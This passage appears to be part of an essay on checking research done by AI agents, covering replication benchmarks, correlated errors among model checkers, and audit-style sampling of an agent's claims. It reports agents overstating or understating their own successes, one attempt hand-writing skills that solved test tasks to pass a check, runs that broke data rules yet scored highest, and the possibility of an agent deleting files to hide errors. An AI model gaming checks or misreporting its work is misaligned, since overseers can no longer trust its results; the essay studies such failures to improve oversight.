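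This problem seems common. In 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, the team found at least one ambiguity that forced an agent to make a choice the paper did not specify. An experienced astronomer could probably resolve some of these from background knowledge. The team's own manuscript also leaves the names of the models and the number of runs to be filled in later.

When a description allows several readings, the second agent should run all the reasonable ones and report the range. The three treatments of unreadable verdicts, for example, gave 12%, 15% and 32% for the same deception experiment. The second agent would appear to confirm the finding if it reported only the 12%, and to refute it if it reported only the 32%.

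### How well agents replicate

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) notes that replication by people has taken hundreds of trained researchers to assess a negligible fraction of the published literature. Agents could cover far more, but they often fail, especially when they have to write the code themselves.

*RECLAIM* (2026) gave four agents 100 machine learning papers each. The most successful agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recovered the published number for 14 of 34 papers in the "Run" group, 9 of 33 in the "Retrain" group, and 4 of 33 in the "Reimplement" group, where the papers had no released code. The agents' own counts of their successes were unreliable and could be too high or too low. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the auditor confirmed 27.

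Falck and colleagues tried to train a better replicator. Their collection of tasks, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. An agent gets the paper with the figure removed and has one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent has to run a faithful smaller version. A language model judge then compares the attempt with the original figure, reads the code and scores whether the experiment tests what the paper describes.

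Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger coding agent. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it was trained on, and on 60% of the held-out test tasks. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

The scores are only as reliable as the judge. Falck and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with human experts on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). It was only 0.19, though the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30. The team deliberately picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

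The individual cases are more worrying for anyone who relies on a second agent. One figure tests whether skills an agent learns while exploring help it with new tasks. Claude's best attempt skipped the exploration and wrote the skill library by hand, including some skills that solved the test tasks. A plot from that attempt could resemble the original without testing the claim. Faraday did carry out the exploration, though Falck and colleagues chose their examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead.

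*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could replicate claims from the social and behavioral sciences using new data. Human teams had already tried to replicate all 39 claims. By criteria the teams had set in advance, 20 attempts succeeded and 19 failed, so an agent couldn't do well by confirming every claim. The agents searched for suitable new data, but for the analysis they received the human teams' data and, in the main test, the teams' code.

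GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims (76.9%). The other three models agreed on 19 to 26. GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for execution, so running the analysis was rarely the obstacle. Finding the data was much harder. In the 19 studies that required a web search, GPT-5 found at least one necessary source in 12 and all of them in only 3. It also agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the code itself. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may well do better.

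The largest tests used papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had agents examine all 168 papers selected for talks. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the agents completed reproductions of 105 papers. They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in 8. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The share of papers with more than 80% of their claims reproduced was therefore 8% or 9%, depending on which article is right.

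Agents ran into missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software, and four papers depended on models that are no longer available, so the low reproduction rate does not mean that more than 90% of the papers are wrong. Agents reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper. When SAI excluded experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed too much hardware, the median rose to 42–50%.

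Some discrepancies look like errors in the papers. One paper reported that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Cost is also an obstacle to full re-runs. SAI estimated that one would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, organized a public event with much smaller budgets. It offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, according to its page *Reproducing ICML 2026*. In 19 days, 1,221 people and their agents examined 2,226 papers, according to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, or 11% of the total. Since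 a conflict requires at least two attempts, the rate must have been higher among papers that several teams tried.

### Reading a failed replication

If agents often fail to reproduce true findings, a failure should lower confidence in a finding only moderately. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(true | failure) = P(true) × P(failure | true) / [P(true) × P(failure | true) + P(false) × P(failure | false)]

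Suppose a checker thinks the deception finding has a 70% chance of being true. Suppose also that the second agent reproduces 77% of true findings and wrongly reports reproducing 23% of false ones, which roughly corresponds to GPT-5's agreement with the human teams. Out of 100 such findings, 70 are true and 30 are false. The agent fails to reproduce about 16 of the true ones and 23 of the false ones. A failure therefore lowers the chance that the finding is true from 70% to 16/(16 + 23), or 41%, which puts the finding in doubt but doesn't refute it.

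The answer changes a lot with the ability of the second agent:

| Second agent | Reproduces a true finding | "Reproduces" a false finding | Chance the finding is true after a success | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually fails | 12% | 1% | 97% | 67% |
| Right about three times in four | 77% | 23% | 89% | 41% |
| Reliable | 95% | 5% | 98% | 11% |

The 12% in the first row is the rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Flash recovered published numbers without released code. The rate for true findings may be higher, since some of the published numbers could be wrong. If an agent like this fails to reproduce a finding, the checker's confidence in the finding drops only from 70% to 67%, while a success is strong evidence for it.

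How strongly a successful replication supports a finding depends on the assumption that the second agent would reproduce only 1% of false findings. That figure is reasonable if two agents would rarely get the same wrong number by chance, but it is too low if they make the same mistakes or the second agent knows the target result. If the second agent reproduced false findings as often as true ones, a successful replication would leave the chance that the finding is true at 70%.

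The type of failure also matters. A crash that is equally likely for true and false findings should not change the 70%, so it is better to record it as "no result". The same goes for an agent that gives up early. In *RECLAIM*, the average unsuccessful attempt used only 29% of its computing allowance. Three such failures by the same agent also shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence, because they may share a cause.

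The second agent can check whether its setup works by first reproducing a known result. Before it trains anything, it could measure the untrained model, which should give about 30%. If it gets 29% and then 28% after training, the failure to replicate should be taken seriously. If it gets 45% before training and 28% after, its test differs from the original in some way. The 28% looks like a failure next to the reported 12%, but the rate fell by 17 points, almost as much as in the first experiment.

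## How independent is a second agent?

A successful replication is strong evidence only if the second agent would rarely reproduce a false finding. That depends on whether the two agents make different mistakes, and they may have a lot in common:

| What the agents share | How both could arrive at a wrong 12% |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Both tend to write parsers that treat unreadable verdicts as honest |
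| Training data | Two different models learned the same mistake from the same public code |
| Prompt | The instructions don't mention refusals, so both agents count them as honest |
| Libraries | A shared function cuts off long replies before the judge reads them |
| Dataset | The same 40 test items are in the training data |
| Metric code | Both use the first agent's faulty parser |
| Sight of the other's result | The second agent changes its settings until it gets about 12%, then stops looking for bugs |

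A researcher can withhold the first agent's code and result from the second, as in the replication protocol, and can change the prompt or the library. Shared training data is harder to avoid, because different companies probably train their models on much of the same public text and code.

An agent that checks its own work can make the same error in both the work and the check. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) studied agents that wrote programs for finite element analysis, which simulates a physical object by dividing it into small pieces. Of 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation, 71 (28.5%) had the same unvalidated assumption or error in the program and the agent's reference calculation. Only 11 had tests too lenient to detect meaningful errors, so stricter tolerances would have solved a much smaller part of the problem.

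### How correlation weakens agreement

Suppose two checkers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the code matches the written method. Each is wrong with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers are always wrong together. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The p² is the chance that two unrelated checkers are both wrong, and the second term is the extra chance due to correlation. With p = 0.2:

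| Correlation r | Both wrong | Both right | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 64% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 68.8% | 11.3% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 73.6% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% |

One checker is wrong 20% of the time. If a second checker agrees, the chance that they are wrong falls to 5.9% when their errors are independent, but only to 15.6% when their errors are correlated at r = 0.6. The correlated checkers also agree more often (87% of the time instead of 68%), so a high rate of agreement can make a pair look more reliable than it is.

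Adding more checkers helps less when they are correlated. N checkers with the same pairwise correlation r provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, which follows from the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). At r = 0.6, five checkers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 1.7.

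In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages had a correlation of about 0.52 and were together worth 1.6 independent evaluations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a majority vote of nine language model judges was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

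### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and the system uses the output that a majority of the programs produce. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

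Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each worked from the same specification to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same errors from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted program.

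The programs were very reliable individually; six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed every time the second did. Two agents' errors can likewise look different and still have the same cause.

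Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, that these shared failures are what matter, and that the critics' study had not tested for them. A NASA-led project with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

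On independence, the evidence favors Knight and Leveson. But they never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work, and figures in their reply show how much it can help. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, a majority of three would have failed on only about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015%, of inputs. The observed failure rate with voting was about 27 times that.

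### The same task with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 language models in total. Each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

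The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Using different agents made identical failures only a little less common. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

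Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting on every combination of three programs. It reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence for the method. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the common mistakes. About a third of the groups still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each, which suggests that two of the three programs in those groups usually had the same fault.

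Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested more kinds of variation. Twelve models solved 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers then measured how much of the gain that voting would bring under independence it actually brought. For groups of three programs:

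| What varies | Share of the possible gain if it is the same for all three | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and rewording the prompt hardly mattered. Even the most reliable pair of models (97%) did not beat the best single model (98%). Failures overlapped more on edge cases, where a second opinion would be most useful. Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty programs and found that, on one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns but most had the same underlying mistake.

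### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

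The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a value of r. Some matches may also come from errors in the answer key, because two models that give the right answer to a mislabeled question count as giving the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway:

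similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. In this simple case the measure equals r. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Language model judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Goel and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and could not show that similarity causes the higher scores.

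*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem in frontier models that judged which of two answers was better. Errors by judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, nearly the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight one.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code. The stronger models they tested failed in more distinctive ways, partly because the weaker ones shared simple mistakes such as using an algorithm that was too slow. However, they did not test the largest frontier models, and they measured whether models failed the same tests, which is different from whether models chose the same wrong answer. So it is unclear whether two of the best current agents would share more errors in a real experiment than two weaker ones.

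A weaker but less correlated checker can be the better choice. When two checkers have different error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Suppose a frontier agent is wrong 10% of the time, and use the correlations from the study of judges:

| Second checker | Its error rate | r | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% | 10% |
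| A weaker open-weight model | 25% | 0.07 | 3.4% | 28% |

The weaker model leaves fewer shared errors, but somebody has to resolve nearly three times as many disagreements.

Taking a vote saves that work but discards useful information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. In a replication, investigating a disagreement is better than letting a third agent outvote one side.

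### Ways to make the second agent more independent

The six steps below are ordered roughly from those that remove a narrow source of shared error to those that remove a broad one. The order is a judgment, since no study has compared all six.

| Step | What it removes | What can still make both agents wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a fresh context | The first agent's result and reasoning | The same model's misconceptions |
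| Use a different library | Bugs and hidden default settings in shared code | A wrong choice of what to compute |
| Use a different model family | Mistakes specific to one model | Mistakes learned from the same public sources |
| Collect new data | Wrong labels, leaks and oddities in the original items | A flawed metric |
| Use a different method | Errors built into the metric or the judge | A badly posed question |
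| Have a person reimplement the experiment | Training that AI models have in common | An ambiguous description, and mistakes that people make too |

A different method for the deception experiment could use multiple-choice questions. Code could then compare the answer given under pressure with the neutral answer, without a language model judge.

In *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, the verifier starts without the conversation of the agent that did the work, and users can set the verifier's model separately. The separate setting matters only if users choose a different model. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, suggests they should. Every model it tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had produced itself than one from another model, even though it was not told where the answers came from.

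*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work, including code and documents. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer.

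Reimplementation by a person is the most independent option, but it costs far more and still isn't fully independent, as the students' programs showed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that agents will make mistakes unlike human ones. If so, a person and an agent would probably share fewer errors than two agents would. But a person's reimplementation doesn't replace new data if it reuses the original 500 test items.

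A laboratory can estimate the correlation r between its own agents' misses by planting 100 known errors. If two agents each miss 20 errors independently, they should have about 20 × 20/100, or 4, misses in common. If they have 14 in common, r is (0.14 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.6. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

### When a second run of the same model is enough

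A model's errors can be random slips, which vary from run to run, or misconceptions, which recur. Suppose a model has a misconception that makes it fail on 13% of tasks every time, and it slips at random on 8% of the rest. It is wrong on about 20% of tasks overall, and the errors of two runs have a correlation of about 0.6. Comparing two runs reduces undetected slips from 7% of tasks to about 0.6%, but leaves the errors on the 13% undetected because both runs share the misconception.

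A second run of the same model therefore helps catch accidents such as a mistyped setting, a skipped file, an invented value or a lucky seed. It also costs little and needs no new setup. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among programs from a single model still gave about a quarter of the gain that independence would have allowed. But if the model counts a refusal as an honest answer, ten more runs will probably all produce a low deception rate.

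## How many results must a human check, and which?

A person eventually has to look at the work, no matter how many agents have checked it. Suppose the deception project has grown, and the agent's final report on all its training methods contains 405 checkable claims. At 20 minutes per claim, checking everything would take 135 hours. Financial auditors similarly have to give an opinion on a company's accounts without examining every transaction.

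### An opinion based on a fraction of the transactions

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, accepts some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much relative to the harm a wrong conclusion could do. An audit has roughly four parts:

1. Assess where errors are likely.
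2. Decide how large an error would have to be to matter to someone who relies on the accounts.
3. Test the company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment.
4. Examine the most important transactions in full and, where necessary, a sample of the rest.

*Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, 2017) illustrates the last part with a company that has added $2 million of buildings and equipment. Five additions account for $1.6 million, and 400 smaller ones account for the other $400,000. The auditor might examine all five large additions, then consider whether to sample the 400 smaller ones. That decision depends on the risk of a material error in the $400,000, not on having already covered 80% of the money.

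A checker can divide the deception report in the same way. They can fully check the five headline claims, such as the fall from 30% to 12%, and check a sample of the 400 lesser claims.

### Which errors are material?

An error is material if it is important enough to affect the people who rely on the accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses the US Supreme Court's test of whether a reasonable investor would probably have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Standard setters word their tests differently, as Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue “Material”?* shows, but the tests generally concern the reader's judgment.

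An error's importance therefore depends on more than its size. An error of $10,000 is tiny for a large company, but it matters if it turns a loss into a profit. Under another US standard, quoted in INCP's *Clarified auditing standards*, auditors consider whether smaller errors in particular accounts or disclosures could influence the decisions of users of the financial statements. For companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 gives guidance on factors other than size, according to O'Reilly's *AU-C 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit*.

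For research, a workable definition is that an error is material if correcting it would change the conclusion or a decision based on it. Suppose a laboratory will adopt the new training method only if it lowers the deception rate by at least 10 points:

| Problem in the report | Effect of correcting it | Material to the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed 3 deceptive replies | The rate becomes 12.6% instead of 12% | No |
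| Training ran for 2,000 steps, not 3,000 | The rates stay the same | No, but it matters to anyone repeating the training |
| The training data contain 40 test items | The fall shrinks to 11 points at worst | No, but only just |
| The model refused half the questions | 24% of its actual answers are deceptive, a fall of 6 points | Yes |
| Irrelevant training data lower the rate to 16% | Only 4 points come from the new method | Yes |

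Small errors can also add up. If three errors each exaggerate the fall by 3 points, correcting any one of them leaves a fall of 15 points, but correcting all three leaves 9, which is below the laboratory's 10-point threshold. Auditors allow for this by setting a limit for each account, called tolerable misstatement, that is low enough to leave room for errors in other accounts. The laboratory should also fix its threshold before the checks begin. Otherwise it could lower the threshold whenever an error turned up.

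### An audit of 138 economics papers

A recent dispute in economics shows what happens when people disagree about materiality. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are known for their research on inequality and taxing the rich. In October 2026, an anonymous auditor published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI-assisted review of 138 papers by one or both of them, many with other economists. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately and recomputed its headline numbers from the authors' data. A third agent tried to refute every alleged problem, looked for more and graded the ones that remained.

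The audit lists 2,035 problems and grades 147 of them as "major", meaning they materially change a core number. Cowen (2026) shared the audit in a blog post of the same title, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, and called for a "radical revaluation" of the work. But Pielke, who writes about science policy, quotes the audit as finding that no problem overturned a core result outright. In the audit's words, "the direction of the main results generally survives, while headline magnitudes often do not".

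Whether a change in the size of an estimate is material depends on what the estimate is used to decide. One of the papers estimates that a minimum tax on Britain's richest households would raise about £10 billion. The audit puts the figure at about £8 billion, using assumptions from a study that the paper cites. If the audit is right, someone who supports the tax in principle would probably still support it, but a finance ministry that had planned to spend the £10 billion would be £2 billion short.

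According to Pielke, Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a billionaire tax. *Proposición 40*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, reports a more substantive objection. Zucman argued that many of the "errors" are methodological choices, and that other researchers have discussed and improved on the work, as is normal in science.

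The audit's figures partly support this objection. By Pielke's account, it describes 94 of the 147 major problems as contested choices and only 53 as defects. One problem that it grades as moderate shows how hard it is to separate the two. Saez and Zucman treat corporate tax as paid entirely by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear some of it. According to the audit, using the agencies' rules would reduce the measured fall in the top 1%'s tax rate after 1950 from 13 points to between 8 and 10. Neither rule is a mistake like a wrong formula, but readers would want to know how much the choice affects the result.

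Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the 53 alleged defects are real because, as Pielke points out, the auditor didn't publish the underlying code or data. According to El Espectador's column, the Harvard economist Jason Furman also used AI and found the audit biased. The audit reports that 97% of major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the papers' claims, but its method may explain some of this imbalance. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's headline claim, so an error that understated the claim could easily get a low grade.

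Sampling could settle part of the dispute. Economists whom both sides trust could draw 50 of the 147 major problems at random and examine them without knowing the audit's reasoning. If they upheld 40, they could estimate that they would uphold 80% of all 147, give or take about 9 percentage points. To estimate what the audit missed, they would need to check a separate sample of papers from scratch.

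### Fifty-nine clean checks

Suppose the laboratory can tolerate errors in fewer than 5% of the 400 lesser claims. If a very large set of claims has an error rate of p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is

P(no errors found) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is about 4.8%. A clean sample of 59 would therefore be unlikely if 5% or more of the claims were wrong, and this is what it means to have 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Smaller sets need slightly fewer checks, because each check covers a larger share of the set:

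| Claims in the set | Random checks needed if none finds an error |
|---|---|
| 40 | 31 |
| 100 | 45 |
| 400 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 57 |
| Very large | 59 |

Checking 55 of the 400 claims would take about 18 hours, compared with 133 hours for all of them. But sampling saves little time on a short report, and it would save none on the ten-claim table in the original deception report. Even if all 55 claims pass, as many as 19 of the 400 could still be wrong.

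Finding even one error changes the result considerably:

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate after 59 checks | Total checks needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 124 |

The PCAOB gives a similar example with 60 items. Finding no errors may be enough to conclude that the error rate is below 5%, but finding two or more may not be, because if the true rate were 5%, about 42% of 60-item samples would contain two errors or fewer.

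A checker who finds one error in 59 results can't check 34 more and accept the report if those are clean. That would raise the overall chance of accepting a report with a 5% error rate from 4.8% to about 7.5%. The plan should include any second stage from the start and use a somewhat larger sample to offset the extra chance of acceptance.

The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether an error comes from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud, and to think more broadly about its implications if it is fraud. In an agent's report, a wrongly rounded percentage may be an isolated slip, but an invented value is a reason to look for more of them even if the rest of the sample has no errors.

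If the source file for a selected claim no longer exists, the checker should count the claim as an error. Auditors testing a company's controls should ordinarily treat a selected item they can't examine as a failure too. If the checker replaced the claim with another, an agent could lower its measured error rate by deleting files that would expose its errors.

These calculations assume that the checker recognizes every error in the sample. Auditors call the possibility of overlooking one "nonsampling risk", and a larger sample doesn't remove it. If a checker notices each error only 80% of the time, it takes 74 clean checks, not 59, to support the same conclusion. If the checker consistently overlooks one type of error, no number of checks will reveal it.

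### Fewer checks when other safeguards work

The sample can be smaller if other safeguards have already caught many of the errors. Auditors express this with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk here is the chance that a material error exists and nobody finds it. The other terms have fairly natural counterparts in an agent-run project:

| Term | Financial audit | Agent-run project |
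|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Chance of a material error if the company had no controls | Chance that the agent's unchecked work contains a material error |
| Control risk | Chance that the company's controls miss it | Chance that unit tests, data validation and gates miss it |
| Detection risk | Chance that the auditor misses it | Chance that replication and human checks miss it |

*AS 2315* further divides detection risk into the chance that the auditor's other tests miss the error and the chance that the sample misses it. In one example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and assumes the worst for inherent risk, 100%. The company's controls miss half of the material errors, and the other tests miss 30% of those that remain. The sample may then have a chance of missing the error of up to

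0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 33%

For the deception report, suppose "material error" means that at least 5% of the lesser claims are wrong. If automatic tests miss half of such cases and a second agent's replication misses 30% of those, 22 clean checks are enough, because the chance of 22 clean checks when 5% of the claims are wrong is 0.95²², or about 32%.

An inherent risk of 100% may be close to the truth. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), started by David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich, has agents write economics papers from public data. He and a colleague checked 1,000 of these papers with an AI verifier, which found at least one severe error in 842, according to *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an *Economist* article in the *Hindustan Times*.

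The 30% is harder to estimate because it has to be the second agent's miss rate for errors that the tests have already missed, which are probably the difficult ones. If the second agent misses 30% of all errors but 50% of these, the sample's chance of missing the problem must be no more than 20%, and the number of checks rises from 22 to 32.

Planted errors can help measure these risks. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer missed 29 and the worst missed 70, but together they missed only 7. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

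The model can also imply that no human sample is necessary. If controls miss 10% of material errors and other tests miss 30% of those, the risk is 3%, below the 5% target. PCAOB notes that a planned sample may then be unnecessary, but cautions that the model is not a complete formula. In agent-run research, both percentages may be guesses, so it seems wise to keep a small human sample anyway, since it can reveal that the guesses were too optimistic.

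### What the report leaves out

Litvak's reviewers missed seven errors, all of them places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Checking a sample of a report's claims would likewise miss an omitted run, because the report makes no claim about it to sample.

To find sales that a company failed to record, auditors sample shipping documents instead of the accounts, then check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Similarly, the checker in the deception project can start with the log of runs and check whether the report accounts for each one.

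A program can compare the whole log with the report to find runs that the report leaves out. If the log contains 200 training runs and the report mentions 198, a random sample of 20 runs has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the missing runs, while the comparison finds both. A person then has to judge whether the agent had a good reason to leave them out.

Without a trustworthy log, readers must try other choices themselves to find out how much the result depends on the agent's choices. Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell estimate, in a calculation cited in *The Economist*'s article, that this would take 50 robustness checks for a human author but an impractical 7,000 for an agent. The number is higher for an agent because it can try far more analyses before reporting one.

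### Sampling in proportion to importance

A simple random sample gives a headline claim and a footnote the same chance of selection. Auditors can avoid this by making an item's chance proportional to its size. In monetary unit sampling, they draw individual dollars and examine the transactions that contain them. If an auditor selects every 20,000th dollar from $1 million of invoices, starting at a random point, a $500 invoice has a 2.5% chance of selection and a $10,000 invoice has a 50% chance. The auditor is certain to select any invoice of $20,000 or more.

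Research has no common unit like the dollar, so the checker has to assign weights. Suppose 100 of the 400 lesser claims directly support a headline claim and get a weight of 5, while the other 300 get a weight of 1. The total weight is 800. A sample of 60 would take one claim for every 13.3 units of weight:

| Type of claim | Number | Weight | Chance of selection | Expected checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
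| Headline | 5 | None needed | 100% | 5 |
| Supporting | 100 | 5 | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| Other | 300 | 1 | 7.5% | 22.5 |

If the 60 sampled claims contain no errors, the checker can be roughly 95% confident that wrong claims carry less than 5% of the total weight, or 40 units. There could still be seven wrong supporting claims or 39 wrong minor ones.

The weights are a matter of judgment, and another checker might give supporting claims a weight of 3 or 10. A less subjective option is to weight each claim by how many other claims depend on it in the lineage graph. This gives too little weight to claims that readers care about but no other claim depends on, which is another reason to check headline claims in full.

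The same applies to choosing which experiments to check. If an agent tries 150 training methods, a person could examine 46 at random. Finding no faults would give 95% confidence that fewer than 8 of the 150 are faulty. At an hour each and $150 an hour, this would cost $6,900, compared with $22,500 for checking all 150. But a clean sample would be little evidence that the winning method is sound, because a method that wins through leakage is not typical of the set. In the flight-delay experiment, for example, only about 3% of the runs broke the data rules, so the whole set could rightly have passed a test for a 5% error rate, but the runs that broke the rules had the highest scores.

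### Shared code and predictable samples

One faulty parser can affect every deception rate in a report, whereas a mistake in one invoice usually doesn't affect the others. Suppose a checker traces 55 claims to their label files and recounts the verdicts with the agent's own parser. All 55 will match even if the parser is faulty, because the recount repeats its errors, so the matches are not independent evidence that the parser works.

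A program processes transactions consistently until someone changes it, so *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* allows auditors to test each type of automated operation just once, provided that the company controls changes and access effectively. For the deception project, the checker could list the code modules behind the claims, test each on cases worked out by hand, and use the recorded hashes to confirm that the agent used the same version throughout. The checker can test every module if there are only a dozen, but with hundreds it makes sense to test those behind the headline claims and sample the rest.

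A sample of claims can also miss a rarely used module. If a module produces only two of the 400 lesser claims, a random sample of 55 has a 74% chance of including neither.

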